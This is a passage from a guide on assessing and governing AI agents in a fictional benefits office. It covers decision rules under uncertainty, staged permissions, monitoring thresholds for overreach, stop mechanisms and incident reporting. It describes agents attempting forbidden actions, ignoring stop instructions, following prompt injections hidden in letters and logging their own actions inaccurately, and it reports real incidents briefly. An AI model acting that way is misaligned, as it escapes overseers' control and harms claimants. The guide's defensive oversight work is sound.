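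The fictional office meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since 100,000 households could lose their income. It only partly meets the condition about probabilities, because it can estimate a range for them. The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy, because £3 million would pay for 60 caseworkers at £50,000 each, and claimants would notice the difference. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't clearly require the office to reject both agents.

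Critics object that maximin is obvious where it applies, since anyone would give up something of little value to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that the principle risks being trivial, but says real disputes seldom involve such an easy choice. He is less convinced by the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because he thinks it wrongly assumes that people always have probabilities to weigh. He is more concerned that a society that paid to eliminate every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left to deal with very bad hazards that have a 90% chance of happening.

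*There is no core to precaution* raises a different objection to Gardiner, that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and offers several practices from navigation as better examples. An agency can similarly start with a few cases, keep a manual process running and watch for complaints without adopting a general principle about worst outcomes.

Sunstein has long defended precaution and criticised maximin. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supported precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected cost of a true catastrophe. He added that politicians may delay action when they must pay now for benefits in the distant future. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but allowed exceptions.

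In his 2024 essay, he tells regulators to consider how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what they would give up to avoid it. A regulator can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. For the office, replacing the full agent with the read-only one costs £1.2 million a year, while giving up both costs £3 million. A precautionary office has a better case for switching to the read-only agent than for giving up both. Maximin cannot justify that compromise, because the read-only agent makes the disaster less likely but no less severe.

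### Limits on bad years and on probability

The office could also look at how the agent performs on average in its worst years. Bank regulators use a version of this measure to decide how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. For the full agent, the disaster accounts for the entire worst 1% of years, so the average is −£97 million. For the read-only agent, it accounts for only a twentieth of them:

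0.05 × (−£98.2 million) + 0.95 × £1.8 million = −£3.2 million

If the office ranks options by this average, it will choose to have no agent. If it only requires the average to be no worse than, say, −£5 million, it can still choose the read-only agent. The ranking also depends on the cut-off. Over the worst 5% of years, the read-only agent averages a gain of £0.8 million and ranks above having no agent.

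The average over the worst 1% of years reflects the size of a loss, which a limit on probability alone does not. But it can stay the same even when the probability of disaster changes a lot. For the full agent, it is −£97 million whether the annual chance of disaster is 1% or 5%.

Nuclear and industrial safety regulators set limits on probability. In Britain, they generally treat an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The fictional office could similarly cap the probability of the mass suspension at 0.1% a year. This would rule out the full agent and allow the read-only one, but the office would still have to look for affordable ways to reduce the remaining 0.05% risk. Halving that risk would cut expected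 losses by at least £25,000 a year.

A ceiling protects claimants from an office that would accept any risk to them if the savings were large enough. It also gives an auditor something definite to check. But it would bar the full agent even if the agent saved £300 million a year and shortened every claimant's wait.

A ceiling on each system's risk doesn't limit the total risk across agencies. If 50 agencies each run a read-only agent with an independent 0.05% chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 1 − 0.9995^50, or about 2.5%. A central government body would have to set the limit on the total.

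### Rules for a range of probabilities

The office can hardly justify a figure of exactly 1%. Suppose its assessors agree only that the annual chance is between 0.1% and 5% for the full agent and between 0.01% and 0.2% for the read-only one. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. The read-only agent no longer clearly passes the 0.1% ceiling, since its range extends to twice that level. If the office applies the ceiling to the top of the range, it must reduce the risk or find better evidence before approving either agent.

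Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) lists several cautious rules for decisions under deep uncertainty. Under Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), the office compares the options by their lowest expected value over the range. The lowest value for the full agent is £3 million − 5% × £100 million = −£2.0 million, and for the read-only agent it is £1.8 million − 0.2% × £100 million = £1.6 million. The office would therefore choose the read-only agent.

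The Hurwicz rule also gives some weight to the best end of the range, where the full agent is worth £2.9 million and the read-only agent £1.79 million. The office would prefer the full agent only if it gave the best end more than about 76% of the weight.

Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available one. That shortfall is at most £1.3 million for the read-only agent, £2.9 million for no agent and £3.8 million for the full agent. All three rules therefore favour the read-only agent unless the office is very optimistic.

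The weakness of these rules is that the most pessimistic assessor can decide the result. If the top of the full agent's range were below 1.4% instead of 5%, the full agent would have the higher expected value at the bad end. The assessment should therefore record who argued for each end of the range and on what evidence.

Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis where the range of probabilities allows it. The read-only agent is worth more than no agent if its annual chance of disaster is below 1.8%. Its whole range is below that, so the office can prefer it to no agent without settling the probability. If the read-only agent's chance is 0.05%, the full agent is better only if its own chance is below 1.25%. That threshold is inside the full agent's range, so the assessors need more evidence on whether its chance is above or below 1.25%.

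If an assessor tries to avoid the problem by averaging over the range, the result depends on what they treat as equally likely. Treating every probability as equally likely gives the full agent an average chance of 2.55% and an expected value of £0.45 million. Treating every doubling of the chance as equally likely instead lowers the average to about 1.25% and puts the two agents almost level. Sunstein calls the principle behind this method essentially arbitrary, and it is arbitrary in the office's case because nothing in the evidence favours either version.

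### The American worst-case rule

Public agencies in the United States have argued about remote worst cases for almost half a century. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before major actions that could significantly affect the environment. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, issued regulations for these statements. According to the Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens*, the regulations required an agency to include a "worst case analysis" if relevant information was unavailable or too costly to obtain, and to indicate how probable the worst case was.

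A 1983 article in Environmental Law Reporter defended the rule as common sense. If an agency doesn't know how much damage a project could do, and cannot or will not find out, it should at least look at the worst that might happen. The article objected to a proposal to exclude extremely unlikely harms.

On 25 April 1986, the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced the requirement. An agency that lacked information now had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the impacts using generally accepted methods. It still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on pure conjecture and stayed within the "rule of reason".

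The Supreme Court upheld the change on 1 May 1989. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and a lower court had ordered a worst-case study of the effect on a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court ruled that the Act itself had never required worst-case analysis. It accepted the council's reason for the change, that the old rule distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

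Lawyers disagreed about how much the council had given up. Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, described the amended rule as a probability threshold. The Supreme Court thought agencies still had to describe remote but severe harms, now on the basis of scientific opinion. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes that the Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska while the Court was preparing its opinion. The spill overwhelmed containment and clean-up efforts.

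The 1986 wording is no longer in force across the federal government. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed all of the council's regulations under the Act from 11 April 2025, and a 2026 rule with the same title made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The council removed them because the President had revoked the order it had relied on for authority to bind other agencies. The Act still applies, and many agencies have issued procedures of their own.

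The 1986 test is still a useful model for AI. The fictional office could meet it by citing precedents for each step of the mass suspension. The office could leave out a scenario in which the agent takes over the national payment system, unless someone could explain how that would happen.

Neither version of the American rule specified how much weight agencies should give the worst case. The Court wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency could describe a disaster in full and then accept the risk.

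### Catastrophic AI risk in public decisions

Some people think AI could cause a catastrophe far larger than any a benefits office could cause, even human extinction. In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of possible global disasters, although his intuition was that climate change was much more critical than the others.

Nobody agrees on how likely AI is to cause horrific harm. Sunstein asks whether the chance within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. Economists such as Milton Friedman held that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, and that this does not make those probabilities a sound guide to policy.

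The case for giving a remote worst case great weight is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and waiting for more evidence would be dangerous. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable in such cases, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. But he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He notes that similar arguments about nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date.

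Most agencies can leave the probability of extinction out of their assessments, for the reason Nordhaus gave about policies. If the fictional office rejects its agent, the chance of a mass suspension falls from 1% to zero, but the chance of a global AI catastrophe barely changes. An agency that funds advanced AI research or gives agents control of critical infrastructure might change it more, and should say how. National governments have to deal with the combined effect of many agencies' decisions.

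In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that AI companies set explicit limits on these larger risks, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the chance of a certain amount of damage. Because they considered estimates of such risks too unreliable to use directly, they advised companies to rely mainly on limits on what a model can do, set with the tolerable level of risk in mind. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide that level. A benefits office could take the same approach by barring any agent whose account can trigger a suspension.

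Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that governments should respond to uncertainty about AI by putting resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, ahead of prevention. They warned that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligent AI could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

The office's figures show why resilience is appealing. The daily check described earlier would cut the maximum loss from £100 million to £4 million. If the check costs £200,000 a year and the annual chance of the fault is 2%, the full agent is worth £3 million − £0.2 million − 2% × £4 million = £2.72 million. The full agent is worth more than the read-only agent could be unless the chance of the fault is above 25%, so the assessors no longer need to agree on whether that chance is 0.1% or 5%.

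The check could also fail. If it misses the fault one time in 50 and the full £100 million loss follows, the annual chance of that loss is 2% × 2% = 0.04%, which is below the ceiling. If it misses the fault one time in ten, the chance is 0.2% and the full agent is barred again. Recovery also does nothing for irreversible harms. A family can receive its missing payments a week later, but nobody can undo human extinction, so prevention matters more for harms of that kind.

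### What the assessor should record

The choice of rule can decide the outcome, so the assessor should record the rule along with the evidence. The entries below are for the fictional office before it considers a daily check.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Credible mechanism | A model update makes the agent request an obsolete certificate, and the payment software suspends claimants who cannot supply it. Past updates and lost settings support each step. |
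| Range of probabilities | 0.1% to 5% a year for the full agent and 0.01% to 0.2% for the read-only agent. The assessors could not justify a single figure. |
| Reversibility | The office can restore payments within a week but cannot undo evictions. |
| Who bears the loss | Claimants lose income and possibly their homes. Taxpayers pay the £100 million. The savings go to the office's budget. |
| Rule used | Highest expected value at the bad end of the range, which favours the read-only agent. |
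| Who chose the rule | The department's board, on 5 October 2026, before the assessors produced their figures. |

Hopster notes that scholars on both sides of the debate about precaution agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. The entry on the mechanism lets a reviewer check this before arguing about probability. The entry on who bears the loss matters because a rule that looks neutral can favour whoever receives the savings. Here, claimants are most at risk but have no part in the decision, so the board should hear from them before it chooses a rule.

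The project team should not choose the rule, because it could run all six and report whichever one favours its preferred option. The assessor should still show the results under the other rules, so that the board can see what it gives up by choosing its rule. If the board then wants the full agent, it can change the rule, but the record should include the date and reason for the change.

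## Setting conditions and watching for change

Under the rule the department's board chose, the fictional benefits office should use the read-only agent, which lists missing documents and leaves every request to a caseworker. The approving officer still has to decide how much the agent may do at first, what safeguards the office needs before the agent starts, and what would make the office stop it.

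### Four possible decisions

The officer can refuse the system, allow a trial, approve it with limits, or approve it without special conditions. Refusal makes sense if no affordable condition would bring the risk within the board's limit, or if the office cannot stop the agent and carry on without it.

A trial is useful for questions that can be settled with a small number of cases. In eight weeks at 50 cases a day, the office would see the agent handle 2,000 cases and find out how caseworkers use its lists. It would learn almost nothing about the mass suspension of payments, since an event with a 1% annual chance has about a 0.15% chance of occurring in any eight weeks. A successful trial is therefore not a reason to remove a limit that was set because of an unlikely worst case.

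Unconditional approval suits a program that only checks forms for blank fields, because staff can see and correct its mistakes immediately. Most agents that could affect someone's income should be approved with limits. Every limit takes time or money, so the officer should be able to say which part of the risk each one reduces.

### Conditions for each kind of risk

Six cyber security agencies jointly wrote the Australian guidance on agents, which the US National Security Agency announced on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups, which the table applies to the fictional office.

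| Risk group | How it could arise at the fictional office | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A technician copies a caseworker's permissions to the agent | The agent has its own account, which can read the case in hand and save a list |
| Design and configuration | The case system checks permissions only at start-up, so one that a technician withdraws at 10 a.m. still works until the next day | The case system checks permissions at every action |
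| Behaviour | The agent takes a shortcut to clear its queue | The agent stops and refers the case when it gets stuck; a person approves consequential actions |
| Structural | The payment software suspends people over the agent's requests | No suspension over such a request until a caseworker confirms it; a daily cap on cases |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell whether the agent or a caseworker asked for a document | A separate identity for the agent, and logs that it cannot alter |

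The agencies illustrate the first group with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted account. The organisation had checked the agent's permissions only once, at launch. At the benefits office, a technician could spend a few minutes each week comparing the agent's permissions with the approved list.

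The Government of Canada bases its advice on two principles. Bounded autonomy means strict limits on the agent's data, tools, permissions and scope, which prevent some failures. Recoverability means that people can pause the agent, stop it and return to a safe state after a failure. Under the first principle, an agent should be read-only by default and get permission to edit or send only for the step that requires it. A person should confirm any action that changes a record or sends something out, unless its impact is demonstrably low and staff can easily reverse it. The full agent's document requests need this confirmation as long as a missed request can stop a payment. If the office ensures that a missed request can't stop a payment, the worst result of most bad requests is a wasted phone call, and the agent might be able to send them without confirmation.

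Canada's example of a ticket-triage agent shows why an agency needs both principles. In the safer version, the agent can only draft replies and cannot change a ticket's status. Any attempt to close a ticket pauses it and alerts the team, and staff have a stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets. During a surge, the agent still triggers closures, but staff notice immediately and reopen the cases. The permission limits do not prevent the failure, but clients still get their service because the team can recover from it. The Canadian guide says the incident "validated" the design, which is too strong for an invented example.

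Some actions are only partly reversible, since the office can correct a letter but can't make a claimant forget it. Holding each day's letters for 24 hours would let staff recall up to 800 of them if they found a fault, but it would delay every claimant by a day. A daily cap on cases would be less disruptive. If the case system blocks the agent from handling more than 1,000 cases a day, a fault that would have closed 20,000 cases overnight can close only 1,000.

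The stop mechanism has to work from outside the agent, by disabling its account, because the agent may ignore an instruction to stop. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services. The fictional office should therefore practise withdrawing all the agent's credentials and record how long it takes.

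### Whether human review works

Agencies rely heavily on human review, but the evidence for it is mixed. In 2022, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look legitimate.

A wrong suggestion can mislead even an expert. In a study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 45%.

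Evidence from benefits offices is scarcer. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of queues in the US food assistance programme, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Caseworkers do not know in advance which answers are accurate, so an office still has to measure how caseworkers handle wrong answers.

The fictional office could borrow a method from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In one of the paper's experiments, participants began with four questions on which an adviser argued for the correct answer either every time or only twice. They did not know whether the adviser was a person or an AI model. The office could train one group of reviewers on only sound letters and another on an equal mix of sound and faulty ones, then plant the same faults in both groups' queues.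 If the second group caught more of them, the office should change its training.

Reviewers also need time. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop after cuts to staff and contractors. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas would let agents run without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and a minimal role. He also wanted a sound risk management framework, an analysis of the networks, a buffer zone within the agency's network and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported human review, arguing by analogy that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

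Rojas is right that a review protects no one if nobody has time to do it. But his conditions mostly concern security. Network monitoring might detect an agent that contacts a strange server, but it would not detect one that sends a polite letter demanding a document the claimant cannot get. For casework, a shortage of reviewers is a better reason to give the agent less to do than to rely on these conditions.

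The fictional office can calculate how many reviewers the full agent would need. The table is based on the assumptions that a letter takes three minutes to check, a document request takes one minute to check, cases average 1.2 requests each, and reviewers reject 5% of letters, each of which takes 15 minutes to rewrite.

| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check letters | 800 | 3 | 40 |
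| Check document requests | 960 | 1 | 16 |
| Rewrite rejected letters | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | | | 66 |

Nine people could do this work if each worked seven and a half hours a day. If people can check carefully for only five hours a day, the office needs 14 at work each day, and about 16 on the payroll to cover leave and sickness. At £50,000 each, 16 reviewers cost £800,000 a year, so the officer should make sure the projected savings already account for this cost.

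The three minutes of review per letter is the easiest figure for a busy office to cut without telling anyone. If the log shows that reviewers spend an average of 20 seconds on each letter, the office is paying staff for four and a half hours a day of clicking rather than reviewing. A useful condition is to link the agent's daily cap to the staff rota, so that the case system releases fewer letters when reviewers are away.

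The office might instead ask to check only some of the letters. That weakens a safeguard, so it needs a new approval, and the number of faults caught will depend on how the office chooses the letters. Suppose eight of the 800 daily letters are faulty, the office can check 400, and reviewers catch 88% of the faults they see. If they check a random half, they catch 3.5 faults a day. Suppose also that the office can identify the riskiest 200 letters, which contain 60% of the faults. If reviewers check all of those and a random 200 of the rest, they catch 5.2 a day. The office needs the random checks because without them it would not notice if faults became more common in letters it considered safe.

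### Expanding in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends deploying agents in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to give them more autonomy and when to withdraw it. However, good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence of how an agent will behave at the next. If the fictional agent spends six months in read-only use without closing a case, that shows only that it couldn't close one. Before granting a new permission, the office should check the live logs for blocked attempts, then test the agent in a copy of the case system with that permission switched on.

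| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List missing documents in up to 300 cases a day | 3,000 lists in a row with no serious error; no overreach in 300 blocked cases with drafting switched on |
| 2 | Also draft letters | Reviewers catch at least 45 of 50 planted faults; no overreach in 300 blocked cases with document requests switched on |
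| 3 | Also request three types of document that nearly every claimant has | Three months of live use in which no payment stopped solely because of the agent's request; staff restore 100 test payments within a day |
| 4 | Request any of the 12 approved types in up to 1,000 cases a day | New approval by the expiry date |

The 3,000 lists would take ten working days at 300 a day and would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%. No stage produces comparable evidence about the mass suspension. Protection against a mass suspension depends on the payment software's setting and the daily comparison of suspensions with requests, so the officer should see both work before stage 3 begins.

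The approval should also define what moves the agent back a stage. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than 40 of 50 planted faults, the agency could withdraw the agent's permission to draft letters that day rather than wait for a meeting. To restore it, a manager would have to show that the checking had improved.

### Reasons to reassess

An approval depends on facts about the system and its surroundings, so the officer should list the changes that would require a new assessment. For the fictional office, the list might be:

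| What changes | Trigger | How the office would find out | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Any new tool or permission | Weekly check of account settings | Overreach tests |
| Data | Any new type of file or database | Request to the data's owner | Privacy review and accuracy tests |
| Users | Anyone outside the income support team | Login records | Study of how people use the output |
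| Purpose | Any use outside the approval | The agent's lists turn up in another team's files | The whole assessment |
| Model version | Any replacement of the model | Version number in each log entry | All tests |
| Volume | A month at 20% above the tested level | Daily counts | Reviewer hours and surge test |
| Law | A new rule or court ruling on benefits, data or AI | Monthly note from the legal team | Legal review |
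| Available models | A public model can do something that the assessment assumed was impossible | Alert from the central digital office | Security tests and worst cases |

The last trigger matters even though the office's own system has not changed, because claimants and attackers can use the new model straight away and the supplier will probably offer it soon. AISI's test of a hardened network showed how quickly security assumptions can go out of date.

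*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, April 2026) makes this kind of monitoring the first of six layers in an adaptive framework. Public institutions would track how long AI systems can work alone, how well they use tools and how reliable they are in particular fields. The other layers are risk tiers, conditional controls, overlapping safeguards, a plan for reorganising the work, and a review every three or six months.

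The conditional controls are "if-then" triggers that automatically impose a stricter control if a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. This lets officials agree on the response before anyone has a reason to resist it. Xavier leaves the thresholds to each institution and acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. A benefits office could not monitor AI capabilities by itself, so a central body would have to monitor them and send alerts. The regular review catches changes that nobody thought to list as triggers.

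Some agencies may want to use a risk tier as a trigger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the actions it can take. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious weakness. This improves on adding up points, but the tier can miss later changes. If the fictional read-only agent scores 1 on 11 dimensions and 3 on data sensitivity, it is already in the top tier, and it stays there when the office gives it permission to request documents. The office should therefore record all 12 scores and treat a rise in any of them as a trigger.

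### A monitoring rule

Some changes show up only in the agent's behaviour. The earlier estimate for the fictional office was 200 attempts at overreach in 200,000 cases a year. If each case takes five actions, that is two attempts per 10,000 actions. A week of 4,000 cases has 20,000 actions, so the office should expect four attempts that week.

The actual number will vary by chance. If attempts are independent and their average rate is steady, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k attempts in a week:

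P(k) = e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

The chances of 0 to 10 attempts add up to 99.7%, so eleven or more would happen by chance in only about 0.3% of weeks. The office could therefore set the case system to pause the agent at the eleventh attempt in a week, which would cause a false alarm about once in seven years. The table shows how well this rule detects a real increase.

| True attempts per 10,000 actions | Expected in a week | Chance that the week reaches 11 |
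|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 18% |
| 6 | 12 | 65% |
| 10 | 20 | 99% |

The rule detects a fivefold increase almost at once, but it would take more than five weeks on average to detect a doubling. The office can add a limit of 29 attempts on the four-week total. If the rate hasn't changed, it should expect 16 attempts in four weeks, and 29 or more would happen by chance in about 0.2% of four-week periods. If the rate had doubled, the total would have a 73% chance of reaching 29.

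A lower weekly limit would also help, but it would cause more false alarms, and a team that has restarted the agent several times for no reason will be slower to investigate the next pause. Nine or more attempts would occur by chance in 2% of weeks, or about once a year, and in 41% of weeks if the rate had doubled. The office could have someone read the logs the same day if the count reaches nine, and pause the agent if it reaches 11.

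The calculation also assumes that one attempt does not lead to another. Suppose the agent always tries five routes when it gets stuck. The average could still be four attempts a week, but they would come from an average of 0.8 cases, and three cases in one week would be enough to pause the agent. That would happen by chance in 4.7% of weeks, about 16 times as often as intended. The office can avoid most of this problem by counting cases with at least one attempt and setting a new limit for that count.

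Limits must also change with the volume of work. At the first stage, 300 cases a day produce 7,500 actions and an expected 1.5 attempts a week, so the equivalent limit is about six. An office that kept the limit at 11 would miss a large increase in attempts.

An unusually low count also needs an explanation. At full volume, the chance of a week with no attempts is 1.8%, and the chance of two such weeks in a row is 0.03%. The agent may have improved, or the logging may have failed.

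Some actions are too serious to monitor by counting. The case system should pause the agent, as in Canada's ticket example, the first time it tries to close a case, change its own permissions or alter a log.

### What the logs miss

An agent can do harm without leaving an obvious trace in its own log. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside the part of the system an organisation monitors, and that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that important entries are hard to find. Investigators may not be able to fill the gaps by rerunning the agent, because it may act differently each time.

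The systems that an agent acts on also keep records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, advises organisations to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and check it against those records. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the advice is sound and easy to follow. If the fictional agent's log shows 960 requests in a day and the case system shows 1,010, someone should find out where the other 50 came from.

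Neither record would flag a needless request for an approved type of document, because the agent has permission to make it. The office also has to watch outcomes, such as suspensions and complaints per 1,000 cases and the share of requests that claimants dispute. It should compare these figures between groups of claimants. There is no settled method for this monitoring. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed research on how organisations monitor AI after deployment, and found repeated calls for more guidance.

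Logs can also create a privacy problem, since a full record of the agent's work would copy claimants' medical and financial details into another system. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the name of each tool, the time, the result and the type of data involved, and to keep the raw data only when oversight, security or the programme's integrity requires it.

### Pausing and restarting

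A manager will hesitate to stop the agent if doing so makes claimants wait. Suppose the fictional office can process 300 cases a day by hand. With 800 arriving each day, a five-day pause leaves a backlog of 2,500. When the agent returns, its cap of 1,000 cases a day leaves room for only 200 old cases, so the backlog takes almost 13 working days to clear. The officer should see these figures before approval and decide whether the office needs more staff who can process cases by hand.

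A partial pause is often enough. If the agent's document requests go wrong, the office can withdraw its permission to make them and let it keep listing missing documents. To do this, staff have to know which function failed. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, advises organisations to plan on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It warns that those unable to see how far an incident extends may shut down much more than they need to.

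US agencies have published advice on when to restart. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cyber security agency, CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that they are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and include policies for shutting down when monitoring fails. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says an organisation should restore a verified version of the system and confirm that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanism work. The organisation should then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and document the risk it is accepting.

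The fictional office should replay the incident many times, because even 60 replays without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%. The approving officer should decide whether to restart, rather than the project team, which will be under pressure from the backlog.

### Who has to tell whom

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to tell the provider and the market surveillance authority immediately if it identifies a serious incident. The provider must report to the authority within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An office in the EU would probably not have to follow this procedure until December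 2027, when the high-risk duties start.

Even after that date, the fictional mass suspension might be hard to report. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by one system. The mass suspension would involve two systems and build up over months. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover harm that arises from interactions between systems or accumulates over time.

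Less serious events can be useful warnings. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) points to recent misbehaviour involving OpenAI that fell below the Act's threshold. The fictional agent's blocked attempt to close a case would also fall below it, because nobody would lose money. The office therefore needs its own rule for such cases, in addition to its legal duties.

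| Event at the fictional office, if it were in the EU | Who tells whom | How fast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a high-risk system | The office tells the provider and the authority | Immediately | AI Act, once the duties apply |
| A claimant's file goes to the wrong person | The office tells the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Within 72 hours where feasible | Data protection law |
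| A payment wrongly stops | The office tells the claimant and restores the payment | Same day | The office's own rule |
| Blocked attempt at a serious action | The agent's owner tells the approving officer and the supplier | Same day | The office's own rule |
| The supplier finds a relevant fault | The supplier tells the office | Within 24 hours | Contract |

The contract matters most for faults that only the supplier can see. Participants in the NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities, as ExecutiveGov reports. A clause for the fictional office might read:

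The supplier will notify the office within 24 hours of suspecting that the model has acted outside its authority, in any customer's system or in the supplier's own tests, if the same could happen in the office's system. This applies whether the cause was the model, a configuration error or an outsider's instruction. The supplier will give 20 working days' notice before replacing the model and keep the current version available during that time. It will preserve the relevant logs for 12 months.

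The sentence about causes covers incidents that the American definition would exclude. According to the National Law Review, the three US agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions in which an agent breaches its operator's controls. They treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the office's contract used that definition, the supplier would not have to report that its model had followed a command hidden in a claimant's letter.

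A contract binds only the agency's own supplier. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, which involved an agent that the agency had never deployed. Similarly, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and TechRadar reports that this went undetected for 72 days. After Anthropic disclosed a series of such incidents, a White House working group stated that AI companies have a duty to report them and repair the damage. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of the statement mentions no means of enforcement or penalties.

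A bill before the US Senate would give some AI contractors 72 hours to report incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would cover only those with at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts that also meet a test based on research spending. Because the reports would go to the Defense Department, a benefits office would still depend on its own monitoring to learn that an outside agent had entered its systems.

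## How a regulator or auditor judges an assessment

The fictional benefits office wrote its own assessment, chose its own tests and set its own limits. Outside bodies may later examine that work. Some can give orders, while others can only make recommendations, and all have limited access to the company that built the model.

### What outside bodies can do

| Body | Evidence it can get | What it can order | Can it act before harm? | Can it reach the supplier? |
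|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (EU and UK) | Documents, and access to systems that handle personal data | A halt to the use of the data; fines | Yes | If the supplier handles the agency's personal data |
| Market surveillance authority (EU, high-risk AI) | Technical records and tests; source code as a last resort | Correction or withdrawal; fines | Yes | Yes, if the supplier is the system's provider |
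| National audit office | The agency's records | Nothing; it recommends | Yes, though most audits cover systems already in use | Mostly through the agency |
| US inspector general | The agency's records, and a supplier's by subpoena | Nothing; it recommends | Yes | For documents |
| Ombudsman | Records that bear on a complaint | Usually nothing; it recommends | Rarely | Rarely |
| Court | Whatever it orders the parties to disclose | An end to a use, a new decision or compensation | Sometimes | If the supplier is part of the case |

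An agency that has to consult the data protection authority about a high-risk system must do so before it starts using personal data in the system. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can ban the use of the data. Each EU country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies. The UK's regulator can fine them but usually prefers a public reprimand, because a fine would come out of the budget for services.

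Market surveillance authorities will enforce the EU's duties for high-risk AI once those duties apply. If the fictional office bought a finished benefits agent, the authority could order the supplier directly to fix or withdraw the product. If the office built the agent on a general-purpose model, the office would be the provider, and the European Commission's AI Office would supervise the model's developer. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that this divided system depends on coordination and on each institution having enough capacity. The Dutch body that coordinates the supervision of algorithms had no formal powers when Segeren and colleagues studied it, and had to rely on informal contacts and other regulators.

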